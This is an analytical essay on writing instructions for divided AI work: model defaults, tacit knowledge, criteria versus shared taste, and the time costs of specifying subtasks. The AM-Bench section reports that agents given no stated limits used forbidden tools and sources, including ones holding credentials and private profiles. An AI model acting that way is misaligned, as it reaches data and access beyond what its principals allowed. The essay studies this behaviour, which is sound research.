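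Real tasks leave far more than four choices open. Fowler observes that human programmers have always filled gaps in specifications too, but they were present and others could review their work. An agent can fill thousands of gaps in seconds, and nobody will look at most of them. The client has no preference about nearly all of these choices, so a guess is almost certain to be acceptable. But small chances of error add up. If each of a thousand choices has a 0.999 chance of being right, the chance that all of them are right is only 37%.

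To write an efficient instruction, then, the analyst needs to know what the client wants and also what the model will do if she doesn't tell it. She can discover some defaults by sending a short instruction and reading the result, then add a sentence for whatever is wrong. That works if the model reports revenue instead of units, which anyone would notice. But a column of shipments looks just like a column of sales, so she will notice that the model used shipments only if she already suspects it.

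### What models guess and what they miss

Yang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *What Prompts Don't Say*, measured defaults directly. They used three tasks in which one instruction has to serve many requests: explaining code, giving travel advice and writing product descriptions. For each task they collected 20 plausible requirements from published instructions and model-drafted lists, keeping those that at least one of three human judges thought important. They wrote instructions that each stated 10 of the 20 requirements and checked how often the outputs met the stated and unstated ones. Small programs or a language model did the checking, and the model agreed with human checkers 95.6% of the time.

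The models were GPT-4o, o3-mini and Llama 3.3, from 2024 and early 2025, so the exact figures are now mostly of historical interest. In 41.1% of cases, a model met an unstated requirement in at least 98% of its outputs. The rate was 70.7% for format requirements, such as opening with a short summary, but only 22.9% for conditional requirements, which apply only in some situations. For example, a travel adviser should mention visas to somebody going abroad and warn them about bad weather, but the models often did neither unless instructed to.

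Conditional requirements are also easy to overlook, because an instruction without them looks fine on most examples. Developers seem to state many requirements that models would meet anyway. Of the requirements that Yang and colleagues found in existing instructions, the models met 65.2% without being told.

Defaults also change between model versions. When Yang and colleagues compared versions of the same model family, 5.9% of unstated requirements got worse by more than 20%, almost twice the share for stated ones. Given the same instructions, the August 2024 version of GPT-4o was 48% less likely than the May version to produce output that was easy to skim. A decomposer who tunes twenty instructions for one model may therefore have to recheck them all when the company replaces it. Stating a requirement gives some protection, even if the current model would meet it anyway.

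Yang and colleagues also tested instructions that state many requirements. When an instruction contained only one requirement, the models met it 98.7% of the time. When it contained 19, GPT-4o met each one 85.0% of the time on average, and Llama 3.3 met each one 79.7% of the time. Some of the requirements conflicted, but the models also missed many that had no obvious conflict. If the misses were independent, GPT-4o would have met all 19 in less than 5% of its outputs. The assumption in the table of four choices, that the model always follows what the analyst states, held fairly well for short instructions but failed badly for long ones on these models. It may be better to leave a requirement out of a long instruction if the model meets it 90% of the time by default.

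This is a reason to divide the task. Meeting five requirements in each of twenty calls is easier for a model than meeting a hundred in one, and Yang and colleagues suggest spreading requirements across the parts of a workflow.

Yang and colleagues also used a program to search for the best subset of requirements to state. On average, the search raised the share of requirements that outputs met by 3.8% and cut the length of the instructions by 41 to 45%. But it needed the full list of 20 requirements and a working test for each, including those left out of the final instruction, so people still had to produce the whole specification. They didn't study developers at work or measure how long such a list takes to write.

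### Missing goals, context and limits

Yang and colleagues studied single calls. In *AM-Bench*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) did something similar with agents that carry out tasks on a computer, such as setting permissions on a folder, transcribing audio or writing a report from access logs. They adapted 48 tasks from two existing sets and wrote each in seven versions. One was complete, and in each of the others the goal, the context or the limits on what the agent might do were ambiguous or missing. In one task, the complete instruction was to count the lines in a file. When the goal was ambiguous, the instruction was to produce a suitable summary, and when the goal was missing, the instruction named the file but not what to produce. In a sales report task, the context specified which data source was authoritative.

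Huang and colleagues tested five current models from three companies, each in four harnesses (the programs that supply a model with context and carry out its tool calls). They ran every test three times, for a total of 20,160 runs. Automatic checks recorded whether the agent completed the intended task and whether it kept to the intended limits, and a run succeeded only if the agent did both.

| Version of the task | Completed (%) | Kept the limits (%) | Succeeded (%) |
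|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 77.0 | 98.7 | 76.5 |
| Goal ambiguous | 25.9 | 94.3 | 25.0 |
| Goal missing | 13.8 | 92.5 | 12.5 |
| Context ambiguous | 30.4 | 91.7 | 27.8 |
| Context missing | 21.0 | 91.9 | 19.4 |
| Limits ambiguous | 72.3 | 46.6 | 33.7 |
| Limits missing | 77.5 | 4.7 | 0.0 |

Without a clear goal or context, most agents failed to finish. With ambiguous context they also used about 70% more tokens, the units of text that companies charge for, possibly because they were locating and comparing data sources. When the limits were left out, the agents finished as often as ever but broke the missing limits nearly every time. That failure is the most dangerous for whoever divides the task, because the result looks right. Vague limits helped a good deal, since a third of the runs with them still succeeded.

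The zero needs careful interpretation, because Huang and colleagues scored the agents against limits that nobody had told them about and placed forbidden tools and sources within every agent's reach. An employee in the same position would also have broken some of these limits. But some of the forbidden sources held credentials or private profiles, and a careful new employee might have left those alone without being told, because that person would have shared the client's idea of what is reasonable, and the agents mostly didn't.

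The scores for missing goals are also somewhat harsh, because agents that sensibly stopped to ask a question received no answer and each run was limited to 300 seconds.

The results also suggest that a model's defaults are hard to predict. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Luna succeeded most often with complete instructions, but ranked fourth and fifth of the five models when something was unclear or missing. The model that best carries out a full specification isn't necessarily the best at filling gaps, so experience with one model doesn't transfer safely to another. Trying an instruction once is also a weak test. With incomplete instructions, DeepSeek V4 Flash succeeded in at least one of three runs 39.9% of the time, but in all three only 11.0% of the time.

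### Coding specifications cut to a short story

*Can your AI agent be cheaper?* (Smékal, 2026), published two months before AM-Bench, seems to suggest the opposite. Smékal took five tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real faults in open-source software with tests for whether a repair works, though some of the tests are flawed. For each fault he prepared a full specification of about 560 to 940 tokens in eight sections. These included a user story (a short account of who needs what and why), acceptance scenarios (concrete cases of the form "given this, when that happens, then this must hold"), edge cases and functional requirements.

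He then removed sections one at a time, and in larger cuts kept only the user story or only the requirements and success criteria. At the extremes, one prompt contained only raw output from the failing tests and another contained the repair itself. An agent running on the model Kimi K3 attempted each of the twelve versions 15 times at three levels of thinking effort, a setting for how much the model reasons before it acts. There were 2,700 runs in total.

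Cutting the specification down to the user story raised the cost of a run by 29.7% but had no clear effect on the share of faults that the agent repaired. That share fell by an estimated 1.9 percentage points, with a 90% interval from a drop of 7.4 to a gain of 3.6. The cost estimate is also rough, with a 90% interval from 5.1% to 58.7%. The increase varied widely by task, at 13 to 24% for four tasks and 115% for the fifth.

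Removing a single section from the specification usually made no measurable difference. Without the acceptance scenarios, though, the agent took 7.0% more turns. Removing the success criteria, which described the same behavior in general terms, had no measurable effect. Raw test output, the least organized text of all, was the cheapest of the realistic prompts on four of the five tasks at low effort. Smékal concludes that concrete cases help more than general statements. Removing the acceptance scenarios added 20.1% more turns at low effort but only 2.1% at maximum effort, so the model could replace much of that detail by reasoning longer. Maximum effort was more expensive, at about 56 cents for an average run compared with 12 cents at low effort.

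### Why the results differ

Smékal's shortened specification still contained the goal. In one task, a data library returned numbers in a wider format than the user had stored them in. The shortened specification still named this fault in its title, explained who was affected and suggested a way to test for it. Smékal mostly removed text that repeated or elaborated on these points. Huang and colleagues instead removed information that appeared nowhere else, and edited the descriptions and outputs of the agents' tools to make it harder to recover.

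An agent repairing software can also look up most of what the instruction leaves out. It can read the program, reproduce the fault and check whether its repair works, so it needs extra turns when a detail is missing. But it can't learn from the files that the client doesn't want anyone to open one of them. The tests in SWE-bench Verified wouldn't have recorded such a breach, because they check only whether the repaired program works. On that narrower measure, the experiments agree quite well. In AM-Bench, agents without any limits completed 77.5% of the tasks, compared with 77.0% for agents with complete instructions.

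Smékal's tasks were also easy for the model. Averaged over the specifications, it repaired four of the five faults at least 98% of the time, so more detail could hardly have improved the results. The faults and their repairs are public, so the model may have seen some of them in training, although Smékal screened the tasks for leaked solutions. Leaving out detail might have caused a larger loss on harder tasks.

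The studies also differed in how long the agents could keep trying. Smékal first stopped each run after 60 turns, and runs with short specifications hit that limit more often. He then repeated the 112 runs that had hit it, allowing 120 turns, and 108 finished successfully. If he had kept the lower limit, he would have counted some runs as failures when a short specification had only made them take longer. AM-Bench's 300-second limit may have had the same effect, but Huang and colleagues didn't test a longer one.

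A short, bounded call works under an extremely tight limit. It gets fixed inputs and one attempt, and usually can't search for anything. Yang and colleagues' calls were closest to this, and their models could only fill in missing requirements with defaults. So a decomposer probably has to write fuller instructions than someone who hands the same work to an agent, and she may not get the reduction in specification that Smékal measured. She can avoid writing some of these instructions by attaching more documents. But if neither document for the French sales figures mentions that dealers were filling their warehouses, the model can't include that in the table, however much thinking effort it uses.

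## What do skilled people know that they cannot write down?

The analyst could have covered the French dealers' warehouses in one sentence if she had thought of them in time. Some of her other knowledge would be hard to put into a sentence, such as when a growth estimate looks too smooth, or how much doubt a board of engineers will accept in a recommendation. People call both kinds tacit knowledge, but the remedies differ. With more time and a good checklist, she could have included the warehouses in her instruction, but more time might not help her explain how much doubt the board will accept.

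The idea goes back to the chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi, who wrote in *The Tacit Dimension* (1966) that "we can know more than we can tell". He gave the example that most people can pick out a familiar face among thousands without being able to say how. *Where Polanyi Meets Galois* (Chuma, Otsuka and colleagues, 2026) retells how he dealt with the police witness, who does manage to communicate a face by composing a likeness from an Identikit, a stock of drawn noses, mouths and hairlines. She can do this only because she can match each drawing against the face she remembers, and she can't explain how she does the matching. The analyst is in much the same position when she judges the emphasis of a summary.

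Polanyi also held that explicit knowledge always rests on tacit understanding, because somebody has to grasp the words and apply them. If so, no instruction is complete. The analyst's instruction for the German sales figures works only if the reader already understands what a row is and what it means for a figure to appear on a page. Any explanation she adds would also depend on what the reader already understands. Models can work from short instructions because their training supplies much of that understanding.

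Polanyi went further and argued that discovery itself needs tacit foreknowledge, since a researcher must sense what a solution would look like before she has one. The economist and computer scientist Herbert Simon replied in 1976 that a test for solutions and some way of generating candidates are enough. Mathematicians can say exactly what would settle Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number above two is the sum of two primes, although nobody has settled it. If Simon is right, a decomposer who can state a test needn't state how to do the work. Chuma and colleagues cite AlphaProof, in which a trained network proposes mathematical proofs and a separate program checks them, as support for this half of Simon's argument. Nobody can state how the network chooses where to look, but it acquired that ability through training, so no one had to write it into an instruction.

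### Unsaid, bodily and shared knowledge

In *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge* (2010), the sociologist Harry Collins sorts tacit knowledge into three kinds by why it goes unstated. People could state relational tacit knowledge but haven't, perhaps because it is secret, nobody asked, or each side assumes the other already knows it. Somatic tacit knowledge is held in the body, like the ability to balance on a bicycle. Collective tacit knowledge is held in a community's practices, and people acquire it by taking part. In a review of the book, Taber (2013) describes Collins's picture of a society whose members' brains are connected somewhat as neurons are within one brain, so that each person draws on knowledge located in the society as a whole.

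| Kind | Example | What a written instruction can do |
|---|---|---|
| Relational | Dealers were filling their warehouses | State it, once somebody notices that it needs stating |
| Somatic | Kneading dough | Little, though a machine may reproduce the skill after people have studied it |
| Collective | Which scientific papers to ignore | Give examples, and leave the judgment to someone who belongs to the community |

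Somatic knowledge matters least here, because short AI calls mostly take in and return text, but it does matter when somebody has to describe a bodily skill in text. When the Japanese company Matsushita was developing a bread machine in the 1980s, the software developer Ikuko Tanaka apprenticed herself to a hotel baker in Osaka. After imitating him for a while, she noticed that he twisted the dough as he stretched it. The engineers needed another year of trials to build a prototype that did the same.

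Collective knowledge is a more serious limit. Collins and Thorne (2026), in *Large Language Models and Scientific Discourse*, contrast a soldier's salute, which is a fixed movement, with a greeting, which may come across as friendly in one place and as a joke or an insult in another. A rule for greetings would need a further rule for recognizing the occasion. Written codes have this problem even in routine work. Spangher, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference*, cite research in which food-safety inspectors applying the same written code to identical conditions disagreed 60% of the time. The disagreement fell when inspectors reviewed each other's work, but not when they were given more rules.

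Relational knowledge therefore takes time to write down, because the decomposer has to notice what is missing and state it. With somatic and collective knowledge, extra hours help less and less, and eventually she has to show examples or judge the results herself. Management scholars disagree about where that point lies. According to Chuma and colleagues, Nonaka and Takeuchi (1995) thought that people could convert tacit knowledge into explicit form through metaphors, concepts and models, whereas Tsoukas (2003) thought that skilled people could only display it. If Nonaka and Takeuchi are right, a firm that interviewed its analysts patiently could end up with good instructions for most of their work. If Tsoukas is right, it would end up with hints that mainly help other analysts.

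### Building a laser from published papers

Collins's best-known evidence concerns relational knowledge. *The TEA Set* (Collins, 1974) studied laboratories that were trying to copy a new gas laser, the transversely excited atmospheric-pressure carbon dioxide (TEA) laser. No scientist built a working copy from written sources alone. Everyone who succeeded had learned something essential through personal contact with someone who had already built a working laser.

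Collins and Thorne explain that the written sources left out the need to keep one of the laser's wires short. The wire joins the top electrode to a capacitor about the size of a car battery. The laser runs on short pulses of high voltage, and a longer wire has more inductance, which means it opposes sudden changes in current more strongly. A circuit diagram represents the wire as a line and doesn't show how long it should be. Someone working from the diagram would naturally stand the heavy capacitor on the bench, making the wire too long for the laser to work. Groups with a working laser mounted the capacitor upside down in a metal frame just above the electrode. A visitor who copied the frame got a short wire without having to know why it mattered. Physicists only later described the difference in terms of inductance.

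After that, one sentence could convey the point. But Collins and Thorne warn against concluding that all such knowledge will eventually be written down. People keep inventing things, and each new practice starts out unstated. Anyone who writes instructions for work at the edge of a field will always be somewhat behind the people doing it.

Collins (2001), in *Tacit Knowledge, Trust and the Q of Sapphire*, reports that Russian physicists measured the quality factor of sapphire, which reflects how slowly a vibration in the crystal dies away, some twenty years before anyone in the West managed to repeat the measurement in 1999. He attributes at least part of the delay to a failure to pass on the tacit knowledge of how to make the measurement. Distrust also contributed, since Western scientists doubted the Russian results until the two sides worked together.

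A reader of the laser diagram could not have seen that something was missing, and the same was true of the analyst's first instruction for French sales. Her problem is milder, though, because the methods of market research have been in textbooks for decades, while Collins studied physics at a stage when even the builders hadn't worked out what mattered. The go-between is the more worrying parallel, because a decomposer may be writing instructions for work she has never done. Collins later gave more credit to what people can learn from long conversation with practitioners, which he called interactional expertise.

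### What experts leave out when they explain

Engineers who built expert systems had similar trouble with knowledge that was already well established. These programs, most popular in the 1980s, stored a specialist's knowledge as explicit rules, for example that a fever with a stiff neck is a reason to consider meningitis. Engineers interviewed specialists, turned the answers into rules, ran the program on test cases and went back to ask about its mistakes. Getting the rules out of the specialists held up so many projects that people in the field called the problem the knowledge-acquisition bottleneck.

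Cho, Funk and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves*, divide the work of recording expert knowledge into two stages. The first is to elicit the knowledge, through interviews or by having the expert think aloud, and the second is to arrange it as rules, decision trees or networks of concepts. Both stages are laborious, and the result may be out of date by the time anyone shares it. An expert who divides up a task does both stages herself whenever she writes an instruction. This is easier for her than it was for expert-system engineers, because their programs could do nothing without a rule, while a language model can often interpret an incomplete one.

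Sullivan and colleagues (2014) compared what surgeons said while teaching an emergency operation to open the airway with a fuller list of its steps. The list came from cognitive task analysis, a structured interview that probes for each decision. The surgeons had left out a large share of the steps and most of the decisions. Hinds (1999), in *The Curse of Expertise*, asked people to predict how long beginners would need for an unfamiliar task. Experts' predictions were less accurate than those of people with moderate experience, and techniques for correcting the experts' estimates helped little. Together the studies suggest that experts leave out points where they had to make a choice, and then underestimate how much difficulty this will cause other people.

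Cho and colleagues tested whether a description drawn from experts' behavior would work better than the experts' own account. They used 700 math tutoring conversations with children in the first five grades. Each conversation ended with a student's mistake, followed by the reply a novice tutor had given and the reply an expert teacher would have given. Earlier researchers had interviewed expert tutors and used the interviews to write a three-step procedure for answering mistakes. Cho and colleagues had GPT-4o, a 2024 model, read some of the conversations and write a list of steps. In other versions, the model was limited to three steps or wrote the list without seeing any conversations.

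They then put each set of steps to use. In one study, GPT-4o followed the steps when replying to students. In another, 456 people with no experience of tutoring mathematics replied to students' mistakes. Most read one of the lists first, while one group had no guidance. The replies sometimes differed clearly. When a student answered 99 to the question "6 times 9 + 2", one reply written without guidance worked through the sum and gave the answer, 56. A guided reply asked the student to find 6 times 9 first and then add 2.

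Steps drawn from the conversations led to better replies than steps from the expert interviews, both when the model followed them and when novices did. They were better mainly on how to talk to the student. This fits Polanyi's claim that we know more than we can tell, but it also shows that some of what experts can't say can still be put into words, since the model wrote some of it down.

A few features of the experiment weaken the comparison. In the first study, GPT-4o wrote the steps, followed them and scored the results. Cho and colleagues had eight experienced tutors rate a sample of replies to check its scores. The tutors agreed well about overall quality, but less well about whether a reply sounded human. The interview-based procedure had only three steps, and Cho and colleagues list a flexible output format as a condition for success, so the experts' account may have done worse partly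 because it was so short.

### Rules that nobody stated

If a model can infer unstated rules from 700 conversations, it may have inferred many more from the billions of pages it trained on. This is the strongest reply to the idea that tacit knowledge limits what AI calls can do. The economist David Autor made an early form of this argument in *Polanyi's Paradox and the Shape of Employment Growth* (2014). He used Polanyi's claim to explain why computers had taken over routine work, for which programmers could write rules, more readily than work that depends on judgment and common sense. He also described how machines could get around this obstacle by inferring from human examples the rules that people apply without understanding them. Language models are such machines, so they may be able to follow rules of a decomposer's trade that she hasn't stated, including ones she couldn't.

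Philosophers and sociologists disagree about whether language models can have tacit knowledge. Budding (2025), in *What Do Large Language Models Know?*, argues that they can, in the sense defined by the philosopher Martin Davies. On his definition, a system has tacit knowledge of a rule if it doesn't represent the rule explicitly but the rule describes a structure inside it that causes its behavior. Behaving as if it followed the rule isn't enough. For example, a program that sorts pictures of cats and dogs correctly might fit both the rule "pointy ears mean cat" and the rule "slit pupils mean cat". Its answers may not reveal which of these features it uses, if either, so an investigator has to examine how the program works inside.

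Her main example comes from Meng and colleagues (2022), who did look inside a language model. They found where it represented the fact that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris and changed the city to Berlin. Afterwards the model also wrote that people walking to the tower pass the Brandenburg Gate. One edit had changed several related answers, as expected if they all depended on the same structure. Budding calls this evidence preliminary. People have also stated the tower's location in print countless times, so the example is better evidence that models can hold rules in an unstated form than that they hold what experts never said.

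Collins and Thorne doubt that models have the knowledge that matters at a research front. Their main case is a survey in which Collins sent a small group of gravitational-wave physicists a paper attacking the standard design of their detectors. One physicist called it "professionally done", but none chose to study it further, because they had never heard of the journal or the author, the author had accomplished little, the paper and the journal mostly cited their own circle, and the paper resembled other crank attacks on relativity. Collins and Thorne argue that physicists learn to judge this way during a long apprenticeship, mostly by talking within small closed groups, and that models have no access to those conversations.

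Collins and Thorne concede that a model might reach the same verdict as the physicists from the statistics of published text. They object that such statistics would also rule out every radical new idea, because a new idea starts with almost no text behind it, whereas physicists sometimes consider a wild proposal if they respect the person who made it. The objection has force, but Collins and Thorne overstate how tacit the physicists' reasons were. A model with a search tool could look up an author's record and a journal's citation patterns. Knowing how much weight each reason deserves, and when to make an exception, seems to require membership in the group.

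Collins and Thorne also make a broader claim, that models appear to grow cleverer only because people have written more down or corrected the models by hand. In 2023, ChatGPT failed on a simple variant of the Monty Hall problem, a probability puzzle, and about a year later models were solving it. Collins and Thorne attribute the change to the published discussion of the variant. That may be right about one puzzle, but it doesn't easily explain results that nobody had published. Chuma and colleagues mention a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, an open problem in algebra, that somebody found with an AI model in July 2026. Anyone can verify the counterexample with a short calculation, so it is the kind of success that Simon's reply allows for, but it doesn't show that a model could tell which fringe paper is worth an afternoon's reading.

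Budding and Collins use "tacit" in different senses, and both could be right. Someone dividing a task among AI calls needs to know whether knowledge that people never state still leaves traces in what they write. In many trades it must. For example, analysts who know that shipment figures mislead will use them differently from analysts who don't, even if none of them explains why, and a model that has read thousands of their reports can pick up the pattern. Where people settle matters by talking and publish only the outcome, their writing contains far fewer traces of what they know.

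### How much of a shared taste fits into criteria

Spangher and colleagues tried to measure how much of people's preferences can be put into words. They collected 2.8 million texts that people had already judged, with 317 million judgments in all. The study had 42 tasks from seven fields, including software, mathematics, law and fiction. Each task was to predict a judgment, such as whether a scientific paper won a prize or how many votes a story received.

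One group of researchers split a preference into four parts. The first is what a program can check, such as whether a software change passes its tests. The second is what written criteria can add, such as whether a proof leaves gaps in its reasoning. The third is shared among the judges but missing from the criteria, and the fourth is noise and personal taste. To estimate the parts, the researchers trained one model on program results alone, another on program results and written criteria, and a third on the texts themselves with the judgments attached. Whatever the third model predicted beyond the second was shared preference that the criteria had missed.

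Votes on short stories in a Reddit forum illustrate the calculation. The score was the probability that a model ranks a preferred text above one that people liked less, so guessing would score 0.5. With 8 criteria, the model scored 0.607, and with 144 it scored 0.665. The model trained on the texts scored 0.792. The 144 criteria therefore captured (0.665 − 0.5) / (0.792 − 0.5), or 57%, of the trained model's improvement over guessing. The first 8 captured 37%, and the next 136 added only 20 percentage points. Spangher and colleagues estimated that further criteria would raise the score to at most 0.668.

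| Judgment | Share of the predictable preference that criteria captured |
|---|---|
| Best-of lists of stories | All of it |
| Votes on jokes | About 85% |
| Prizes for scientific papers | 64% |
| Acceptance of scientific papers | 61% |
| Citations of scientific papers | 58% |
| Crowd ratings of stories | 57% |

The criteria captured 85% or more in software, mathematics, law and journalism, although individual software and mathematics tasks fell short by up to 28% and 26% respectively. Jokes were easier to put into words than Spangher and colleagues had expected. The gap tended to be wider where more people took part in the judgment (a correlation of 0.46 across 28 tasks). That fits Collins's idea of knowledge held by a group, though a correlation of that size leaves plenty of room for other explanations.

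Two people then read 50 texts per task that the trained model rated highly but the criteria did not. They could often name the quality that the criteria had missed, usually clear writing, a twist or novelty, but had difficulty describing it in more detail. An instruction to be clear and surprising is easy to write but may add little.

Spangher and colleagues say they haven't shown that the gap is tacit knowledge of the kind a person holds. Their criteria came from automatic searches and a language model, and no specialist wrote any for the study. A good editor might have closed some of the gap for stories, but if the tutors studied by Cho and colleagues are typical, she might also have left out things that the automatic search found. The judgments were also sometimes poor measures of quality, since citations partly reflect attention.

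For someone checking the results of AI calls, the gap matters most when two results are both decent. When the two kinds of model disagreed about which paper was most likely to be cited, the one trained on the texts was right 4.4 times as often as the one that used criteria. For votes on stories, it was right 1.5 times as often. Someone who divides a task, passes her criteria to a second call and accepts whatever scores highest loses the part of her judgment that the criteria leave out.

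### What the trade knows and what one client knows

A model can learn a taste that thousands of people share, because they leave evidence of it. The scheme that Spangher and colleagues use groups one person's preference with noise, because it doesn't help predict what anyone else will choose. But when that person is the client, their preference may be the most important part of the decomposer's job.

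The model may already contain knowledge that is common to a trade, whether or not anyone has stated it, but it almost certainly lacks knowledge specific to one firm, project or client, however easy that would be to state. The analyst has both kinds of knowledge.

| What the analyst knows | Who else knows it | Where a model could get it |
|---|---|---|
| Shipments run ahead of sales when dealers build up stock | Most of the trade | Training on published reports |
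| French dealers were filling their warehouses that year | People who sold bikes in France | The trade press, if anyone wrote about it |
| The client's database counts returned motors as sold | The client's accounts department | An internal note, if she attaches it |
| The client's chairman once lost money when a government withdrew a subsidy | A few people at the client | Her instruction |
| How much doubt the board will accept in a recommendation | People who have presented to the board | Earlier reports, with the board's reactions |

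How hard something is to put into words has little to do with whether a model already has it. The returned motors can be described in one short sentence, but no model could guess them. The tone of a market report is very hard to describe, yet a model will usually get it about right. The decomposer can therefore leave out much of the trade's knowledge, including parts she would have struggled to put into words, and use the time to write down dull local facts. She is least likely to think of these facts because everyone she works with knows them. Some users complain of a "cold start", meaning that they have to supply such facts again for every new call.

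A model's trade knowledge can also mislead it. Collins and Thorne describe "overshadowing", in which one answer is so common in print that a model keeps giving it even when a small change to the question makes it nonsense. A client's situation often differs slightly from the standard one. Suppose the motor maker sells only to workshops that convert old bikes. Nearly everything in print about the motor market concerns manufacturers of new bikes, so a model may advise on contracts with those manufacturers even though the instruction mentions workshops. The analyst may have to say explicitly that the usual advice doesn't apply.

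The board's tolerance for doubt is the hardest entry in the table, because it is local and difficult to state. Polanyi's account and the tutoring experiment suggest showing examples instead of writing rules. But Cho and colleagues had 700 conversations, with an expert's reply to every mistake. The analyst may have three earlier reports for this client, two of them by a colleague who has since left, and no record of which parts the board liked.

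## When does specifying a subtask take longer than doing it?

Each fact about the client that the analyst writes into an instruction takes her a few minutes, and with enough facts to write, she would finish faster by doing the subtask herself. She reaches that point earlier than it may seem, because she also has to read the result and sometimes correct it.

### A time account for divided work

Let W be the hours the analyst needs to do the whole task by hand. If she divides it, she spends D hours understanding the task and cutting it up, and J hours joining the parts. Each subtask takes her s hours to specify and c hours to check. She accepts the result with probability p. If she rejects it, she needs r hours to repair it, so repairs take (1 − p) × r hours per subtask on average. Dividing the task saves time if

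D + J + the sum over all subtasks of [s + c + (1 − p) × r] < W

All of these are her own hours. The model's running time doesn't count, as long as she can do something useful while she waits.

The following numbers are illustrative. The report takes 40 hours by hand, and she can divide it into twenty subtasks or into forty that are half as long. With twenty, s is 0.5, c is 0.4, p is 0.8 and r is 2. With forty, s is 0.4, c is 0.3, p is 0.9 and r is 1.

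| Her hours | Twenty subtasks | Forty subtasks |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding and dividing (D) | 6 | 6 |
| Specifying | 20 × 0.5 = 10 | 40 × 0.4 = 16 |
| Checking | 20 × 0.4 = 8 | 40 × 0.3 = 12 |
| Repairing | 20 × 0.2 × 2 = 8 | 40 × 0.1 × 1 = 4 |
| Joining (J) | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 35 | 41 |

Dividing the work into twenty subtasks saves her five hours, but dividing it into forty takes her an extra hour. The shorter calls succeed more often and halve the time she spends on repairs, but each instruction is still more than half as long, because it has to define a cargo bike, name the documents and specify the output format. If the time to specify and check each subtask had also halved, to 0.25 and 0.2 hours, forty subtasks would have taken 31 hours and been the better choice. Forty subtasks would probably also take longer to plan and join than twenty, so the table likely understates their total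 time.

If the 40 hours divide evenly, each of the forty subtasks takes an hour by hand and 0.8 hours with AI. Using AI saves her twelve minutes per subtask, or eight hours in all, but dividing the task and joining the results take nine hours. Someone who decided separately for each subtask would use AI every time and lose an hour overall.

Suppose the analyst repairs a rejected result by doing the subtask herself, so that the repair time r equals w, the time the subtask takes by hand. The call then saves time on average only if specifying and checking together (s + c) take less than p × w, where p is the chance that she accepts the result. With p at 0.8, she has to specify and check a two-hour subtask in less than 96 minutes, and a ten-minute subtask in less than eight. If she can repair a rejected result by adding a sentence and running the call again, she can spend longer on specifying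 and checking and still save time.

The same arithmetic can show whether one more sentence is worth writing. When a repair takes two hours, a sentence that takes five minutes to write saves time on average if it raises the chance of acceptance by more than about four percentage points. Adding "sold to riders" to the instruction with four open choices raised that chance from 0.10 to 0.41, which would save 37 minutes on average. Most further sentences save far less. An essay from the technology publisher O'Reilly argues on similar grounds that the least total effort lies between a vague prompt, which leads to repeated correction, and a full formal specification. It recommends more specification for predictable work such as converting data, where tests are easy to write, and less for exploratory work. It also counts the time someone spends reviewing the specification before anyone runs it, which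 people tend to forget.

### Ten minutes per person

In late 2018, the research group Ought tried an extreme form of task division, with people in place of AI calls. It had 103 volunteer programmers work on problems from Project Euler, a website of mathematical puzzles that people solve by writing programs. Each programmer had ten minutes, then passed the notes and code to someone who hadn't seen the work before. Together they spent 48 hours on 40 problems and solved four.

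The organizers thought that a player working alone would need 20 to 90 minutes per problem. If so, 48 hours would have been enough for at least 32 problems. But they didn't run a rigorous comparison, and many of the relays were short. Only 25 of the 40 problems reached more than five players. The players were also new to relays and might have improved with practice.

Before adding anything, each player had to read what the others had left. If that takes h minutes of a ten-minute turn, only 10 − h minutes are left to work on the problem. An hour's worth of work then needs six turns if h is zero and fifteen turns, or two and a half hours, if h is six. If h is ten, the players never finish. One player remembered sometimes spending the whole turn reading a ten-page document. In the longest relay, which had 41 players, a mistake in one line of code was still there at the end because ten minutes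 weren't enough to find it in a large program.

The same player made the most progress when somebody had left a clear next step that didn't require understanding the whole problem, such as writing a fast test for prime numbers. One of the organizers later recommended planning each part by first deciding what it must return. The analyst's instruction for the German sales figures does this.

A language model can read ten pages in seconds, so h is close to zero for the machine, but the decomposer still has to write notes that a newcomer can use. Her advantage over the relay players is that she is responsible for the whole problem and spends D only once, whereas each of them spent part of it again.

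### The ceiling on what better models can save

If the model were free and never made a mistake, the analyst in the twenty-subtask example would avoid the eight hours of repairs but still spend the other 27, saving 13 of her 40 hours, or 32.5%. In general, if specifying, checking and joining take 60% of W, perfect execution saves at most 40%, which makes her at most 1.67 times as fast. This is Brooks's formula, with the model's part of the job as the share that a new tool can remove. In the twenty-subtask example, she breaks even only if she accepts at least 67.5% of the results.

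The ceiling can change as models improve, though. A model that is better at guessing what she wants needs shorter instructions, which lowers s, and she would stop checking its work if she knew it never failed. But she can learn that only from a long record of checked results, and current models don't have such a record for professional work generally. The research institute Epoch AI tested six models on tasks from its own staff's work, and *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none met Epoch's standard for an employee.

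When execution takes less time, the other terms can get worse. Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, studied 718 firms that adopted AI coding tools at different times, using records of 300 million events such as code changes and calendar entries. Both coding assistants and agents raised coding productivity, but the gains didn't fully reach the firms' output. With agents, the obstacle was review, which took longer, drew more comments, and sent a larger share of code changes back for revision. In the account's terms, c and r rose and p fell as execution time fell, so a ceiling calculated from the old figures would be too optimistic.

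### What changes when a specification gets used twice

So far the analyst has written every instruction from scratch, but some of her calls resemble each other, as the six competitor profiles do. Suppose that adapting an existing instruction takes 0.1 hours. If the twenty subtasks fall into five kinds of four, specifying takes 4 hours instead of 10, and the total drops from 35 to 29. If the forty subtasks fall into ten kinds of four, specifying takes 7 hours instead of 16, and the total drops from 41 to 32. Dividing the work into forty subtasks now saves eight hours instead of losing one, so whether fine division saves time depends heavily on how much the subtasks repeat.

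The next report of the same type takes even less time. If the client now asks about scooters and the analyst needs 2 hours to adapt her plan and 0.1 hours for each instruction, she spends 23 hours in all. Of those, 19 go into checking, repairing and joining, which reuse doesn't shorten. She can reduce the checking by turning some of it into code, for instance a script that confirms that each number appears on the cited page. Writing the script is specification work too, but she does it only once, and the script checks every row.

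Writing a specification takes the least time per use when the same call runs hundreds of times. *Human-AI Collaboration* gives the example of a researcher who sets up a chain of tools and agents to extract publication details from papers and analyze their abstracts, then verifies the results only if necessary. Half an hour of specification spread over 300 papers comes to six seconds a paper, but the time spent specifying a one-off recommendation to a board can't be spread over other uses.

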